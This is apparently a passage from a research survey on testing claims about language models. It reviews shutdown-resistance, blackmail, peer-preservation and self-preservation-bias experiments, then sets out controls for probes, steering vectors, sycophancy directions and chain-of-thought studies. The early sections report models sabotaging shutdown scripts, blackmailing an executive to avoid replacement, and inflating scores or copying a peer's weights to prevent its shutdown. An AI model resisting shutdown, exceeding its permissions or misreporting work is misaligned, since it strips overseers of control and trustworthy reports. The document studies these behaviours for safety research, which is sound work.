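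In 2008, Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. This argument is known as instrumental convergence. A model might therefore resist shutdown only to finish its current task, without any drive to survive beyond it. The dispute is largely about whether the experiments show this kind of resistance or a lasting drive to survive.

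### Math problems interrupted by a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, published the first results in mid-2025. Each model worked in a small computer environment and requested simple math problems one at a time. Partway through, it saw a notice that the computer would soon shut down. The model could let this happen and leave the problems unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown program.

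OpenAI's reasoning model o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs, which included no instruction to allow it. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

Some commenters objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that shuts down can't finish its task. Palisade therefore told models to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and OpenAI's codex-mini still interfered in 47 percent of runs. Palisade also tried a prompt that gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Clearer wording reduced the interference, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often interfered.

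Palisade also looked for a survival motive by warning models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. All the models tested with this warning interfered substantially more often. However, Palisade considered the warning unrealistic and thought the models had probably taken the situation as fiction.

### Putting shutdown first

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. After the notice, requesting the next problem would trigger the shutdown, so the team counted a model as compliant only if it made that request immediately.

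| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown given priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same priority, and the model told it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task | 100% |

The team also ran o3 and o4-mini in the last three conditions, with 500 samples per model, and neither tried to avoid shutdown.

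Gemini's 7 percent compliance rate rests on a broader definition of non-compliance than Palisade's. Saving results, submitting answers early or looking at a file all counted, whereas Palisade counted only successful interference with the shutdown. The other 93 percent of episodes therefore did not necessarily involve sabotage. The original instructions had not told the model to abandon its answers, so trying to save them was hardly disobedient.

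Gemini's written reasoning was mostly about the task. When it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the problems or at least keep its progress. It also often considered that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. This suspicion appeared in 33 percent of non-compliant episodes under the original instructions (about 310 of 930) and 89 percent with the warning (about 140 of 160). Non-compliant episodes without the suspicion therefore fell from about 620 to about 20.

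These figures cover only non-compliant episodes, so they can't show whether the suspicion made non-compliance more likely. Written reasoning can also differ from what caused the action. But the reasoning and the effects of changing the prompts both support the team's conclusion that ambiguous instructions explained the behavior better than a survival drive did. The team added that its results did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

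### What full compliance rules out

If a model fails to comply at a true rate r, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 episodes is

(1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰.

This is 5 percent when r is 0.3 percent, so the Gemini results are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent. For o3 and o4-mini, with 500 samples, the limit is about 0.6 percent. A rate of 0.3 percent would mean 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns.

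Besides changing the order of priority, the clarified prompt told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently taking this to be the way to accept shutdown. The strict definition had counted those misunderstandings as failures, so part of the rise from 84 to 100 percent may have come from explaining how to comply. The team also tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment. They worked less well than the team's own, even though one explicitly gave shutdown priority.

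A more basic problem is that an instruction can outweigh a motive without removing it. A simple model makes this easier to see. Let T be the pull toward finishing the task, S the pull toward staying on for its own sake, and C the pull of the instruction to allow shutdown. Then

Δ = T + S − C  and  P(resist) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

The clarified prompt lowers T and raises C. If resistance then disappears, S must be well below C − T, but it doesn't have to be zero.

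Telling a model that it will be wiped and replaced should raise S if the model has a survival drive. But the team added this message only to a prompt that already produced full compliance, where a rise would be hard to detect. Lindsey's unrelated yes-or-no questions had the same weakness. The table shows what happens if the message raises Δ by 1, using an invented starting rate in the second row.

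| Prompt | Non-compliance before | Non-compliance after | Expected failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance warning only | 16% | 34% | from 160 to 340 |
| Shutdown given priority | 0.03% | 0.08% | from 0.3 to 0.8 |

An experimenter would easily see the first change but almost certainly miss the second. This may be why Palisade's "never run again" warning had a clear effect and DeepMind's message had none, since Palisade's models were already resisting in some runs. Adding DeepMind's message to the prompt that had produced 84 percent compliance would have been a more sensitive test.

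The condition with shutdown after the task is more informative, because T is close to zero and C comes from an ordinary request rather than an emphatic one. All three models still complied, so any drive to stay on was too weak to override that request. However, this condition did not include a threat to delete the model.

### Resistance that explicit instructions did not remove

A small replication reproduced both groups' main results on one model. In a one-week project for BlueDot, an organization that runs AI safety courses, a participant tested o4-mini 100 times with each group's style of prompt in Palisade's environment. The model interfered with shutdown in about 15 percent of runs with Palisade's prompt and in none with prompts modeled on DeepMind's. After 100 runs without interference, the true rate could still be up to 3 percent, but the prompts clearly made a difference.

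Palisade's later study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), found much stronger resistance. The study covered more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials (95 percent confidence interval, 96 to 98), even when explicitly instructed not to.

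That refutes the idea that any explicit instruction will stop the behavior, but the DeepMind team's narrower claim about its own prompts and models still stands. A high rate of resistance also doesn't reveal the motive, because a model could be just as persistent in finishing a task as in trying to survive. Schlatter and colleagues connect the resistance to incomplete tasks, as their title indicates.

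One result fits neither explanation well. Models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, than when it was in the user's message. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize developers' instructions over users', so if the models were only unsure which instruction took priority, moving the shutdown instruction to the system prompt should have reduced resistance. A survival drive also gives no reason to expect that the move would increase resistance.

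A reader of Palisade's first report proposed that reasoning models resist shutdown because their training rewards them for completing tasks that a program grades, so they act as if a grader were always present. The reader rewrote the prompt to award points for allowing the shutdown once the notice appeared. Under this prompt, adding a line saying that the model would never run again did not appreciably increase resistance. The reader had tuned the prompt on two of the models, which makes the results for those two less reliable, and low resistance may again have hidden a small effect.

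### Whether protecting a task is the same danger

A critic objected to the DeepMind team's interpretation on grounds that don't depend on the numbers. The critic argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is following exactly the reasoning theorists warned about, which doesn't require the model to value its own existence. A clear instruction may outweigh this reasoning in one situation, but developers can't list every harmful action that might help a model reach its goal. For example, a prompt that permits shutdown would not stop the model from reporting its user to the government.

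A member of the team replied that the source of the goal matters. In the math experiment, the user supplied the goal and could also limit how the model pursued it. A model with its own goal, which persisted across conversations, might ignore such a limit. The team member considered that kind of model much more dangerous and thought Palisade's experiment provided little evidence of it.

The critic answered that a persistent goal isn't necessary. A model would behave much the same if it worked out afresh in every conversation that staying on would help with its current task. They disagreed about whether people can reliably control a model's goals and limits by stating them in plain language. The team member expected this to become easier as models improved, while the critic expected instrumental reasoning to become stronger with more training on long tasks.

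The clarified prompt therefore weakens the case for a separate survival drive, but it has little bearing on the critic's claim. The original Gemini episodes are some evidence for that claim, because the model's reasoning connected the shutdown with failing the task.

### Blackmail without a goal conflict

Experiments that give the model no task to protect could separate the two motives more clearly. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed models in a simulated company, where the models found emails about a plan to replace them and about an executive's affair. Many models used the affair to blackmail the executive. In one version, the researchers gave the model no explicit goal and said that its replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed the executive.

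In the simple model above, T should be small in that version, so the result is better evidence of a survival motive than the math problems. But T may not be zero. Some models wrote that they had served the company well and that replacing them would therefore harm it. Others doubted the claim that the new system had the same priorities, and some wrote explicitly that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the behavior came from a mixture of an inherent desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup.

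Later experiments support a larger role for the assigned goal. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind study from March 2026 found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents a chance to break a rule when doing so would help with a task. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful affected rule-breaking more than raising the stakes or describing a threat to the agent's existence.

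Role-play is another possible cause. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) tests whether agents sabotage their work by placing Gemini models in 17 scenarios that give them a reason to do so. It reports misbehavior in about 2 to 3 percent of simulated runs and attributes many of these cases to "overeagerness", which includes both excessive role-play and excessive pursuit of goals. A model acting out a familiar story about a threatened AI could blackmail someone without having a stable drive to survive, though the harm would be the same.

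### Protecting another model

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would protect another model from shutdown. They asked it to grade the other model's work or manage the files containing its weights. Doing the task properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. They never told the model to protect its peer. All eight models tested protected the other model in some runs, for example by inflating scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the weights to another server. The highest rates reached 99 percent.

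Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not emphasize the assigned task, so emphasis on the goal can't explain the results. Completing the task would also have required allowing the shutdown. Ambiguity about whether to finish a task, as in the math experiment, is another poor explanation. But protecting someone else is not self-preservation. Potter and colleagues considered several possible causes, including role-play, patterns in the training data and an overly broad idea of harm from safety training.

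In *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, a low grade would shut down another AI agent in some runs and get a human employee fired in others. Across four models, misbehavior rates did not differ significantly between the two conditions. This is evidence against a special loyalty to other AI systems and fits a general reluctance to harm a colleague. But with only 50 to 100 runs per condition, the margin of error for a difference between rates near 50 percent is about 14 to 20 percentage points.

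The replication supported the main finding that models protect trusted peers more, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. The original researchers also got different results when they reran that model with their setup unchanged. The closed model may have changed between the two runs, so exact percentages for such models can quickly become outdated.

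Mentioning a peer also seems to make a model protect itself more. In Yang's experiment in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, it raised self-preservation from 1 to 43 percent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. A fixed drive for survival would not obviously depend on whether another model is present. The peer may give the model another reason to keep running. In Potter and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that its peer would lose its partner if it were shut down. Mentioning a peer may also make the model more likely to draw on a story about AI solidarity.

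### Changing who bears the cost

If a model protects itself, its decisions should change when the same loss falls on someone else. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this by asking models whether a company should replace its current AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same performance figures both times.

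In 13 of the 23 models, the model favored itself in both roles in more than 40 percent of scenarios. Random answers can't account for this bias. A model answering at random would favor itself in both roles 25 percent of the time, but it would favor the other system in both roles just as often, and the real models almost never did that.

Advocacy could explain the bias, because a model assigned to one side may argue for that side whether or not its own operation is at stake. Migliarini and colleagues added an outside evaluator with no role in the decision. Models answering as the replacement generally agreed with the evaluator, but the most biased models often disagreed with it when answering as the current system. Most of the bias therefore appears in the role that faces replacement, but the comparison does not show whether a survival motive or advocacy causes it. Having the model represent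 a product other than itself would be a better control.

Telling Qwen3-30B-Instruct to accept replacement lowered its self-preservation bias from 76.6 to 32.1 percent. Migliarini and colleagues interpreted the remaining bias as a sign that self-preservation competes with instructions. But the same instruction lowered the bias from 33.2 to 3.2 percent in the version of the model trained to reason, so some of the first model's remaining bias may reflect poor instruction-following.

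In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared closely matched decisions by 15 models acting as agents with tools. They counted an episode as self-preservation if the agent tried to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The table's rates for comparison scenarios count the same kind of resistance, even when the agent itself has nothing to lose.

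| Decision | Agent's own stake | Rate | Comparison | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a deception probe | The probe will monitor the agent | 21% | It will monitor another agent or a person | 7% |
| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to replacement and deletion | 24% | The score changes nothing | 5% |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds nothing others need | 10% | It holds a free clinic's only copy of some notes | 54% |
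| Choose which services survive a cost cut | The agent would go | 51% | An ordinary tool would go | 64% |

The first two comparisons are good evidence that a threat to the agent itself can change what it does. The third shows that concern for other people can have a much larger effect. In the last, agents protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves, though the difference was not statistically significant. A researcher who tested only the agent's own removal could have mistaken a general reluctance to cut a service for self-preservation.

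When agents faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of all episodes in which they resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10 to 3 percent, while the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12 percent. Making the work less dependent on the agent roughly halved the share citing the task and left the share citing the agent's fate unchanged. Stated reasons can be misleading, but these changes are what one would expect if the agent's fate and the task influenced resistance separately.

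The results do not show whether the first influence is a stable motive or part of a role that the prompt suggests. Knowing that the situation is a test does not seem to remove it, because two models whose reasoning nearly always mentioned a test still resisted in 29 and 48 percent of episodes. The influence also varies between models. Lowering the stakes cut successful resistance by 39 percentage points in Claude Haiku 5.5 but barely changed it in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

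### Directions for self-preservation

A few studies have looked for the motive in activations. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) computed a "self-preservation" direction for three models with about 8 billion parameters. They then gave the models scenarios with two options, a safe one that could lead to the model's shutdown and a risky one that would protect it. Activations during the response lay further along the direction when the model chose the risky option.

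That correlation is weak evidence of a motive behind the choice. A response that chooses the risky option usually contains text about survival, and a direction for self-preservation should respond to such text regardless of what caused the choice. Measuring the activations just before the response would avoid this problem, but Lu and colleagues emphasize the correlation with activations during the response.

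Steering the models by adding the direction increased the share of risky choices, and subtracting it reduced that share. This is evidence that the direction influences the decision, although the main text includes no comparison with random vectors of the same size. The direction might promote talk of survival, or the risky option's wording, rather than a drive to survive.

Changing the prompt also had a large effect. Adding a paragraph that stressed the model's mission raised Qwen3-8B's risky choices from 8.2 to 46.4 percent, while a paragraph about the model's value to society raised them to 14.6 percent. Lu and colleagues interpret both as strengthening self-preservation. But the mission paragraph also included the claim that shutdown would make the model useless, so the experiment can't separate concern for the task from concern for survival.

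*Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models* reports that a steering vector built from responses to Zen koans, short paradoxical stories used in meditation, lowered blackmail by Gemma 3 27B in a replacement scenario by 46 percentage points. The vector was distinct from both the self-preservation and refusal directions, so reducing blackmail did not require changing the self-preservation direction. The blackmail may still have had a survival motive, since steering can block an action without removing its cause. But a drop in blackmail is not enough to show that an intervention has reduced self-preservation.

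In the same model, removing the refusal direction raised the share of responses that affirmed self-preservation from 11.4 to 61.4 percent. Safety training may have hidden a drive that was already there, or the removal may have made the model more willing to affirm whatever the question suggested. The second effect may also explain why both correct and false reports of injected thoughts increased when Macar and colleagues removed a refusal direction. Asking the altered model to affirm unrelated claims that it normally denies would help separate these explanations.

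## Which controls each kind of claim needs

A few controls recur in the cases above, and which to try first depends largely on the kind of claim. For each kind, the table gives the control that takes the least effort among those that can provide strong evidence against the claim, and a case in which it did.

| Claim | Cheapest decisive control | Result that counts against the claim | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
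| A probe reads a concept | Change the suspected cue and keep the concept, then do the reverse | The score follows the cue | Evaluation awareness: a probe classified user requests as tests once they looked like exam questions |
| A feature represents a concept | Insert the feature's top words into unrelated text | The words alone activate it | Reasoning features: inserted words had large effects on 44 percent of candidates |
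| Steering shows a cause | Keep the vector and change the question or the answer labels | The vector still favors the same word or letter | Steering controls in the first section: vectors for social norms followed the letters A, B and C |
| A component stores or computes something | Find a prompt on which the proposed rule and the full model disagree | The component follows the rule and the model doesn't | Circuits: a second "Mary" in the sentence |
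| A model reports its own state | Ask an unrelated yes-or-no question under the same intervention and compare logit differences | Both answers shift equally | Introspection: whether 1+1=3 |
| A tool reveals hidden content | Give a capable reader the text without the tool | The reader does as well | Tools that describe activations: transcripts alone predicted the effects of edits as well |
| A behavior shows a motive | Make the instructions clear, then let the same loss fall on something else | The behavior disappears, or is as common when the model has nothing to lose | Shutdown resistance: Gemini complied every time once shutdown had priority |

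Failing one of these tests is usually more informative than passing it. A probe that passes a layout test, for example, may still respond to topic. One paper can need controls from several rows. Someone who finds a "deception" feature, steers with it and concludes that the model intends to deceive has made three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

### The order of work

The controls are most useful when researchers plan them before they see the result. A reasonable order is:

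1. State the claim, including the model and the kinds of input it covers.
2. Write down the dullest explanation that would produce the same evidence, such as a common word, a format or a general push toward "yes".
3. Find an input, or a comparison, for which the claim and the dull explanation predict different results.
4. Check that the test can detect the concept in a case where it is known to be present. This is called a positive control.
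5. Fix the prediction, the sample size and the thresholds.
6. Run the test and reduce the claim to what the result supports.

For the second step, it helps to list everything that differs between the two sets of examples used to build a probe or vector. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such a difference by building steering vectors for ten concepts from examples of which about 90 percent shared one topic. A vector computed by subtracting averages had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for that topic, and its steering score fell by 46 percent.

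Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, followed most of this order. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector came from the difference between activations under an instruction to apply that framework and activations under a neutral instruction. The dull explanation is that both vectors mainly carry a request to apply some ethical framework. Any two vectors can be written as

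v(Kantian) = s + d  and  v(utilitarian) = s − d,

where s is the part they share and d is the part that distinguishes them. A comparison with random vectors can't reveal that s does all the work, because random vectors don't contain s. Xu and Sun therefore compared each vector with the one for the rival framework.

A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1 for each framework, in steps of 1/6. Xu and Sun decided in advance that a useful vector should raise its own framework's score at least 1/12 higher than the rival vector did. As a positive control, a written instruction raised the requested framework's score and lowered the other's. In all three models, the confidence interval for this difference between vectors was entirely below 1/12 at every steering setting in the main experiment. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built the same way, reached 1/12 at a higher strength,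 so it was possible to pass the test.

This is good evidence that the two ethics vectors were interchangeable at the strengths tested, but it doesn't show that the models lack information about how the frameworks differ. Steering along d alone at higher strengths recovered 25–40% of the written instruction's effect.

### A claimed sycophancy direction

In an invented example, a researcher claims to have found a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researcher collected conversations in which a user states a false belief, and computed the model's average activations when it agreed minus its average activations when it corrected the user. Subtracting this direction while the model runs makes it agree with mistaken users much less often, and subtracting random vectors has no such effect.

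The direction may represent agreement of any kind rather than sycophancy, since every user in the examples was wrong and the two always occurred together. The published evidence leaves both possibilities open. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) concludes that its steering direction captured general agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) finds that directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement start to diverge around layer 10 and are nearly orthogonal by layer 25 (cosine about 0.07).

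The two explanations predict different results when the user is right. Removing sycophancy should leave the model's agreement with correct users unchanged, whereas removing agreement in general should lower it. The researcher chooses 800 factual questions that the model answers correctly when the user gives no opinion, and writes two versions of each, one in which the user believes the right answer and one in which the user believes a wrong answer.

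The measure is the logit difference between the answer that agrees with the user and the one that disagrees. Half of the prompts end with "Am I right?" and half with "Am I wrong?", so a simple push toward "no" cancels out. In a small pilot, steering lowered this measure by an average of 1.8 when the user was wrong.

The researcher then sets thresholds for the drop when the user is right. A drop of 0.36 would be a fifth of the pilot effect, and 0.9 would be half of it.

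| 95 percent interval for the drop when the user is right | Verdict on the sycophancy claim |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 0.36 | Survives |
| Includes 0.36 | Left undetermined |
| Entirely above 0.36, but partly below 0.9 | Weakened |
| Entirely above 0.9 | Refuted |

A verdict counts only if two conditions hold. First, steering must again lower agreement with mistaken users by at least 1.2; otherwise, the original effect has not replicated. Second, as a positive control, an instruction to agree only with correct statements must lower agreement with mistaken users and lower agreement with correct users by less than 0.36.

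The sample has to include many phrasings as well as many questions. If the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation σ and between phrasings with a standard deviation τ, the standard error for n questions spread evenly over k phrasings is

SE = √(σ²/n + τ²/k).

The pilot suggests that σ is about 2 and τ about 0.3.

| Questions | Phrasings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.21 |
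| 800 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 800 | 20 | 0.10 |

With 800 questions and 20 phrasings, a direction that has no effect on agreement with correct users would pass the control about 94 percent of the time. With only 100 questions, it would pass about a third of the time. With only one phrasing, the researcher would calculate a standard error of 0.07, which is too low because it reflects only the variation between questions. The full design takes 3,200 prompts, and each needs only one next-token prediction.

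Suppose the positive control works, and steering lowers the measure by 1.7 when the user is wrong and by 1.3 when the user is right, with an interval from 1.1 to 1.5 for the second figure. This result refutes the claim, but the researcher can still say that the direction affects agreement.

Counting answers instead of measuring log-odds would have made the vector look highly selective. On a question where the model initially agrees with a mistaken user 60 percent of the time, a log-odds drop of 1.7 lowers agreement to 21 percent. On a question where it initially agrees with a correct user 98 percent of the time, a drop of 1.3 lowers agreement only to 93 percent.

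The researcher could next build a direction from the difference between agreeing with mistaken users and agreeing with correct ones. This would cancel out general agreement, but the new direction might represent false statements rather than pleasing the user, because a model that agrees with a mistaken user also endorses a falsehood. Having the model write wrong answers for a quiz, with no user opinion to please, would distinguish between these two explanations.

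### Prompting as a baseline for steering

Anyone who proposes steering as a way to control a model should compare it with prompting. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *AXBENCH* for 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models. A judge model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the original instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. The paper separately tested how well each method detects a concept in a text.

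| Method | Steering score | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1, the best steering method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen on labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Wu and colleagues found that prompting was the best way to make a model express a concept, and that counting words detected concepts much better than SAE features chosen by their labels. They attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to bad labels, and note that word counts benefit from regularities in text written by language models. Choosing features using labeled examples solved most of the detection problem but did not improve steering, so a feature that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering.

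In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with four models and ten simple topics, such as coffee and San Francisco. Interventions through SAEs, probes and other interpretability methods often made the text less coherent and did worse than prompting.

Newer methods have narrowed prompting's lead and sometimes reversed it. On AxBench, prompting still beat Xenos and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.97 to 0.78. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, their method scored 80.3 and prompting 58.7. But they tuned their settings for each concept and used short instructions as the prompts, so better prompts might close that gap. Heyman and Vandeputte (*Steer Like the LLM*, 2026) trained steering to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, and the result compared favorably with prompting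 on AxBench. They also found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering makes the same change at every token.

Prompting therefore remains a necessary baseline, although steering no longer always loses to it. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) recommends always comparing against prompting because it is simple and flexible. But the comparison mainly measures usefulness, so the result doesn't show whether a direction is part of how the model produces the behavior or whether it is named correctly. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), AxBench checks for side effects only on instruction-following and fluency, so it would not reveal that a "sycophancy" vector also suppresses agreement with correct users.

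### Published proposals for standards

Friedman and Duede recommend severe testing, a standard from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo. A severe test is one that a claim would almost certainly fail if it were false. They propose testing a model's behavior across different prompts, earlier conversations, available tools, and training or system instructions.

One example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. An engineer planning repairs may treat a bridge as unsafe without believing that it is. Both states guide action, so a probe trained on true and false statements is unlikely to distinguish them. Belief should depend on the evidence, whereas acceptance also changes with the practical stakes. A severe test would therefore change the stakes while holding the evidence fixed.

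Severity measures only how reliably a test rejects false claims. A test that rejects every claim is perfectly severe but useless, which is why the order of work includes a positive control. The counterexample test for reasoning features had no positive control, and no feature passed it. Friedman and Duede also accept that a result in one context may not hold in another, so severe testing would support narrower claims than many papers make.

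*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain responses to emotion, because they had not corrected for making many comparisons. The equivalent check for a language model is to apply the same interpretability method to B copies with randomized weights. The p-value is

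p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper uses 100 copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers.

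Comparing a probe on a trained model with one on a random network can show that the probe succeeds because of the text rather than anything the model learned, but not which learned property it detects. Klein's probes for opinions of the service also responded to opinions of the food. They might well still beat probes on random networks, because a trained model probably represents both opinions better than a random one does. A claim about which property a probe detects therefore also needs a test that changes the wording.

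The most specific proposal is for studies of whether a model uses its written reasoning. Researchers often corrupt one part of a chain of thought, give the chain back to the model and measure how far its accuracy falls. A large fall supposedly means that the corrupted part was important to the model's answer. Garcia (2026) points out in *The Last Word Often Wins* that the chains in many benchmarks end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so corrupting the end may only give the model a wrong answer to copy.

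On grade-school math problems, corrupting the last third of the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. Without the answer line, the same kind of corruption lowered it by 4 points. When Garcia left the reasoning intact and changed only the final line to a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5-7B got none of 200 problems right. These results strongly support the simpler explanation for models of this size.

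Garcia proposes three minimum requirements:

1. Test the model on the question alone, to check that it needs the chain.
2. Record where the chains state the final answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.

These three requirements can reveal the problem but don't resolve it. A study could meet them all and show that only the end matters without establishing whether the model uses the last steps or copies the last line. Repeating the experiment without the answer line distinguishes the two. Garcia recommends this when applying the protocol but doesn't list it among the requirements.

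### How controls mislead

Some controls remove the concept along with the cue. In the section on reasoning features, regressing out the dataset label would have reduced any linear probe to chance accuracy, whatever it had detected. An edit can also add a new cue. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B gave answers with the wrong sign on 94 of 100 problems, even when the reasoning was uncorrupted. A more neutral sentence avoided most of these sign errors, but accuracy was still only 27 percent, compared with 61 percent with the answer line. Researchers can detect such damage by running the edited prompts without the intervention under study.

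Results from a single prompt can be just as misleading. The framing experiment in the section on evaluation awareness reversed a trend by changing one description. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, the model gave in to users 93 percent of the time with a casual prompt, 5 percent with a neutral one and 2 percent with one that presented the model as an expert. Steering reduced agreement with correct statements by only 3 percent under the casual prompt but by 30 percent under the neutral one. Testing only the casual prompt would have suggested that steering barely affected this agreement.

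Failing to observe an effect in a small sample does not show that the effect is absent. As with the shutdown experiments, a behavior that never occurs in n trials could still have a true rate of about 3/n. Similarly, a difference between two conditions may fail to reach significance only because the sample is small. For a control to show that two conditions are the same, the researcher should state the largest acceptable difference and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it, as Xu and Sun did with their margin of 1/12.

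A measure can also hide a shift, as answer rates did in the sycophancy example and may have done in the introspection experiments, where logit differences were more informative. Scores from a judge model depend on the judge. Xu and Sun found only weak agreement between two judges on how Kantian a response was, so they also counted how often the two rival vectors produced identical responses. At the lower strength, this happened in a fifth to more than half of the pairs, depending on the model. In two models, nearly all of these responses differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the answer in the same way. In the third, most matched the unsteered response, and those pairs show only that the vectors were too weak to have an effect.

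Finally, a control can mislead if it uses a different model from the one in the claim. When the final line was wrong, Qwen 2.5-7B solved none of Garcia's problems, but Qwen 2.5-32B solved 94 percent. A control on the smaller model would wrongly discredit a study of the larger one. The same problem arises when outside researchers use open models to judge Claude's introspection, or apply a probe to a model that has been trained further since the probe was built.

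### The case against a fixed checklist

Requiring every paper to pass a standard list of controls would have drawbacks, because early work often aims to find something worth testing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly excludes such exploration from its framework. Contrast-consistent search became useful to the field partly because Burns and colleagues published it before anyone knew what else it might find. Researchers can allow for this by matching their wording to their evidence. Describing a result as "a direction that separates these two datasets" requires few controls, but calling the same direction "the model's sense of being tested" requires many.

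Good counterexamples can also take a lot of work to produce. Most of Klein's edits to opinions of the food failed a quality check, and CHIVE needed dozens of new responses for every edited prompt. A small group may not be able to do this for every claim. That is a much weaker argument against requiring word counts, unrelated questions and comparisons with a prompt, which usually take fewer resources than the original experiment. Tests against randomized networks also take fairly little compute for many methods, because they don't require training another model.

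A checklist can also give false reassurance. A reviewer using one could have ticked off Lindsey's unrelated questions and Nguyen and colleagues' check on prompt length, although neither control fully ruled out the dull explanation. The reviewer would have needed to judge, in each case, whether the control could have produced a different result if the dull explanation were true.

The hardest objection to answer is that some internal states can't be isolated with prompts. For example, a model recognizes a test from cues in the text, so changing whether it recognizes the test normally means changing the text too. Researchers can vary many cues and look for what stays constant, but they can't be sure they have tried them all.

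In some systems, no input can show which internal units the output depends on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One could explain the output as depending only on A, only on B, or on both, and all three explanations predict the right output for both possible inputs. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, which refutes the explanation that uses only B. The same edit to B refutes the one that uses only A. To test claims like these, a researcher has to edit the activations, because changing the prompt can only show whether the result holds for other inputs.
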